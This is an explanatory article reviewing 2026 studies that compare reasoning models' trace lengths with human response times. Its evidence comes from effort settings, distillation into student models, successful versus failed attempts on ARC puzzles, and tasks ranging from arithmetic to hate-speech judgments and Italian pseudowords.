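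De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, supports this with evidence that models can benefit from traces that mix languages or degenerate into near-gibberish, and that on some tasks meaningless filler tokens work as well as written steps. In those cases, the extra passes through the network may be what helps, and the length of the trace would then measure computation that its words don't describe.

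However, the length could also measure text that doesn't help the model reach its answer. Suppose a model adds a list of numbers in its first pass and then writes one line about each number, because it learned to present sums that way. It would write more lines for six numbers than for three, and people also take longer over six. The length would then closely match human response times, even though the model had the answer before it wrote the first line.

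Token counts alone can't distinguish these two cases, but editing the trace can. If a researcher deletes or alters part of the trace and the answer stays the same, that part probably wasn't needed. In the four-in-a-row experiment with edited traces, the passages about distant moves added to the model's token count but had almost no effect on its choice.

### Turning the effort up and down

In another letter, published before Hu's, Ivan Vankov and colleagues tried to vary trace length by setting the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B to low, medium or high effort. The setting had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, and the model wrote lengthy traces even for problems as simple as 2 + 2. Vankov and colleagues concluded that the model may write long traces because it has learned to do so for certain kinds of problem, rather than because the problem requires the work. De Varda and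 colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and grow with the complexity of a problem.

Reasoning models get nearly all the arithmetic right, so extra work has little room to raise their accuracy. Arthur tested the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 160 questions about which of two explanations best fits a short story. High effort raised overall accuracy only from 82.5% to 86.3%. On the third of questions that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 54% to 69%, while the easiest third showed no such benefit. At least on this task, longer reasoning seems to help on questions the model would otherwise often get wrong, and an average over mostly easy problems can hide that benefit.

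Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changes the match with human response times. They ran both GPT-OSS models at all three settings on six of the original tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles. The average match within tasks was almost the same at each setting, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.51 or 0.52. The correlation across task averages stayed at about 0.89.

They took this as evidence that the match is a stable product of training. But the effort setting barely changed trace lengths. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens was nearly the same at low and high effort, and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. If trace lengths hardly change, their correlation with a fixed set of human times can't change much. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting acts as an upper limit on length, which most traces don't reach.

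Even a setting that doubled every trace would have left the match intact. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithm of the token count, C, with the logarithm of the human time, and

log(2C) = log 2 + log C

Doubling the length of every reasoning trace doesn't change its correlation with human response times, because every length is scaled by the same factor. A stable correlation therefore doesn't show that the extra tokens are useful, or that the model and people have more in common than a response to difficulty.

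The statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors favored "no difference" by about 2.4 to 1, below the 3 to 1 that researchers usually require to call evidence moderate.

Their results on arithmetic are more informative, because they show which features of a problem lengthen a trace. Hu and Wang compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones. The harder version got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. These were the same 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that gave almost the same traces, so the count overstates the strength of the evidence. Some comparisons are also easy to pass, since a third number gives any model more to write about.

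Carrying is a better test because a problem that requires it, such as 27 + 15, can be the same length as one that doesn't, such as 23 + 15. People were clearly slower when they had to carry in problems written in digits, but not reliably slower in problems written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, and the smaller model reproduced it less well. A tendency to write more for longer problems wouldn't explain this. But the pattern doesn't show that the model carries the way people do, because almost any column-by-column method needs an extra step for a carry.

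### Copying the steps

If a model's traces match human response times, another model could perhaps learn the same allocation of effort by copying them. Developers often train small models this way, using a method called distillation. They have a large reasoning model write out solutions, then adjust a smaller "student" model until it tends to reproduce them. The student learns from a complete record of intermediate steps, whereas most models of human decisions learn only from choices and response times.

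In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with R1 itself and with the same six models before distillation. The first half of the title refers to a Chinese idiom about someone who fails to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgets how to walk normally.

| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
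|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six students before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six students after distillation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

Distillation made the students more accurate but weakened their match with people. The students learned roughly how long the teacher's traces are overall, but not which problems get longer ones. The correlation between the students' and the teacher's relative token counts was 0.39 before distillation and 0.32 after it, a small drop that could be due to chance.

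Hu and colleagues explain this by how each model learns. A student gets equal credit for copying every token, whether a decisive step or a "hmm". Reinforcement learning rewards the teacher for reaching the right answer, so it learns to keep long traces where they helped. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning can't fully explain the match. The students had a correlation of 0.53 before they were trained on the teacher's traces, and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.56.

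The fall in correlation with human times from 0.53 to 0.34 also can't be explained by their conclusion that students stretch their original responses by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is. They based this conclusion on the finding that the students needed about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as before, but that ratio describes averages. Multiplying every trace by 2.44 would leave the correlation at 0.53, just as doubling every trace would. For it to fall to 0.34, the students must have lengthened some traces much more than others, in a pattern that fits human times less well.

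Some of the uneven lengthening may come from how the researchers ran the models. Each model always chose its most probable next token, which Arthur notes makes reasoning models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves. A student that loops on an easy sum will produce a very long trace for it. Hu and colleagues also counted the whole response for the original models but only the reasoning part for the students. Neither problem seems likely to explain the entire drop, but repeating the experiment with several runs per problem would give more convincing results.

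Some independent evidence suggests that small student models allocate length badly. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten reasoning models on tasks with 30 levels of difficulty. Most wrote more as the tasks got harder. The smallest, one of the six students in the distillation study, wrote more on the easier language tasks. None of the ten passed a second test, which required the effort spent on two problems combined into one question to equal the total effort spent on them separately.

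The distillation results show a risk in the proposal to train networks on human process data. A network can learn to produce intermediate steps that look right, and answer better as a result, without learning what made the original steps longer on one problem than on another. Researchers have to compare the length of the steps problem by problem to find out whether it has learned this, because the average length may be right even if it hasn't.

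### Success and failure on the same puzzle

A correlation across problems shows which problems get more work, but not whether people and models keep going, try something else or give up once a problem turns out to be hard. In the following invented example, half of all attempts succeed on each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Person succeeds | Person fails | Model succeeds | Model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
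| Easy | 24 seconds | 20 seconds | 1,000 tokens | 1,300 tokens |
| Hard | 72 seconds | 60 seconds | 3,000 tokens | 3,900 tokens |

On average, people take 22 seconds on the easy puzzle and 66 on the hard one, while the model writes 1,150 and 3,450 tokens. Both averages triple, so the two measures rise in the same proportion from one puzzle to the other. But within each puzzle, people take longer when they succeed than when they fail, while the model writes more when it fails.

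Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found this pattern in real data. (This is Han-yu Wang, not Tianhong Wang, who worked with Hu.) The main analysis used 400 ARC puzzles, with about 4,100 human attempts and the traces of six reasoning models. Wang fitted the formula

log t = α + β × correct + β_model × (correct × model) + solver effect + puzzle effect + error

where t is the duration of an attempt, in seconds for people and tokens for models. "Correct" is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, and "model" is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for a person. The puzzle effect gives each puzzle its own baseline, so a puzzle that takes everyone a long time doesn't distort the comparison. The solver effect does the same for models that generally write more than others. In people, success changes the logarithm of the duration by β. In models, it changes it by β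 + β_model.

The estimate of β_model was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since e^(−0.66) is about 0.52, the ratio of successful to failed durations was about half as large in models as in people. In Wang's separate analyses of the two groups, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones on the same puzzle, while successful model traces were about 21% shorter than failed ones.

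Records of people's actions suggest that they spent some of the extra time editing the grid. They made more edits in longer attempts, and adjusting for the number of edits cut the difference in time between successful and failed human attempts roughly in half. Among the failures, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people apparently gave up early while others worked hard and still got it wrong. The models' failed traces contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of the same length.

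On intuitive reasoning, the difference between people and models was in the same direction but smaller, at −0.41. The results for relational reasoning are harder to interpret. When Wang analyzed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. But in a joint analysis of the 58 problems they shared, the models' successful traces were shorter than their failed ones, with an interaction of −0.97. Each problem's baseline in the joint analysis comes mainly from the much larger human sample. If a problem is hard for models but not for people, its baseline will be too low for models, and their long failed traces will look unusually long. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few problems could determine the result.

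The ARC result doesn't have this weakness, because the effect has the same direction in the separate analyses as in the joint one. But the data contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so Wang could compare a success by DeepSeek-R1 only with another model's failure on the same puzzle, not with one of its own. The other model may have written more and still failed because the puzzle was harder for it. Running each model many times on the same puzzle would show whether its failures are longer than its successes.

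The human data have a similar gap, because they don't identify which attempts came from the same person. Careless people may finish quickly and fail on every puzzle, which would make successful attempts look longer even if nobody decided to give up. Successes also don't take longer in all human thinking. Professional chess players' slower moves tended to be worse, even after researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the position. A professional in a tournament has more reason to persist than a volunteer with an online puzzle.

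Wang proposes an experiment to find out whether the models' persistence pays off. Researchers would randomly assign a limit on the number of reasoning tokens, run the same model on the same problem many times at each limit, and measure

p(correct | token limit, model, problem)

If this probability keeps rising with the limit, long failed traces may be a side effect of a strategy that works on average. If it levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra tokens contribute little. The experiment would also be a better answer to Vankov and colleagues than changing the effort setting, which barely altered the traces.

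### Where the match holds and where it fades

Arithmetic and formal logic have a visible structure, so a model could learn to write more for certain kinds of problem. Arthur chose the questions about short stories partly to avoid this. For example, the form of one question doesn't show how hard it is. In the story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The reader has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance.

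The 120 participants took longer to answer longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67, so Arthur removed the effect of length from both the response times and the token counts. The correlations between times and token counts then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.20, a difference that could have been due to chance. People's times were inconsistent, which limited how much of their variation any model could explain, and even the best model explained only about 35% of that amount.

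The length of a single trace is also a noisy measurement, just as one person's times would be a poor guide to how long people usually take. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on each question, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and averaged the token counts. Averaging raised the correlation with human response times from 0.41 to 0.55. The original within-task correlation of 0.57 may therefore underestimate how closely token counts match human response times.

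In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) tested judgments that have no correct answer. 1,854 people and six reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by varying the slurs in each pair. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, the reader has to consider other things, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens.

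For single decisions, the correlation between people's times and token counts was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each of the 28 combinations of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The correlation for single decisions was low partly because only one person judged each pair, and people differ greatly in how fast they read and decide. Averaging hundreds of decisions removes most of this noise. When Davidson instead averaged random groups of the same size, the correlation stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, because random grouping averages away the differences in difficulty along with the noise.

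The high correlation therefore means that people and models find the same kinds of decision difficult. Calling it a 0.9 match between a person's thinking and a model's would be misleading. As with the bird and the car, Davidson changed one feature that affects both people and models, and both responded. But because Davidson chose the feature beforehand, the experiment at least identifies something they respond to, which a correlation across ready-made problems doesn't.

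The match is weaker for everyday probability judgments. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people and eight reasoning models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely one event was to follow from another, such as crops dying if there is a drought. Each of the 210 questions had at least 25 human ratings. The correlation between trace length and human response time was at most 0.25. Trace length correlated more strongly with how much people's ratings differed from one another, reaching 0.50 for Gemini 3.

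People also took somewhat longer on questions they disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.31. If disagreement were the only link between Gemini's traces and human response times, we would expect the two to correlate at roughly 0.50 × 0.31, or 0.16. A modest correlation between token counts and response times could therefore arise entirely because both increase on disputed questions, without any further similarity in how people and models work through them. The models wrote more about disputed questions but did not give the kind of uncertain answers that people gave. Their ratings hardly varied between runs and rarely fell in the middle of the scale.

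*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) found almost no match between people's response times and the token counts of two reasoning models. Italian speakers saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer to it in meaning. In a second experiment, the target was invented and the options were real. The models were tested with two prompts in each experiment, and only one of the eight resulting correlations was statistically significant, at 0.28. With eight independent tests, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck is about one in three. Each experiment had only 50 items, so the tests could have missed a weak correlation, but they would very likely have detected one of 0.57.

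The models often failed to choose the same words as people, too. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because language models receive text in chunks based on how often letters occur together, not on which parts of a word carry meaning. GPT-4o, for instance, receives the invented word *silargloipe* as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". An Italian reader may notice a familiar ending or a hint of another word that these chunks obscure. Anyone who adds three numbers step by step must perform certain operations, but the difficulty of an invented word depends on what it reminds the reader of.
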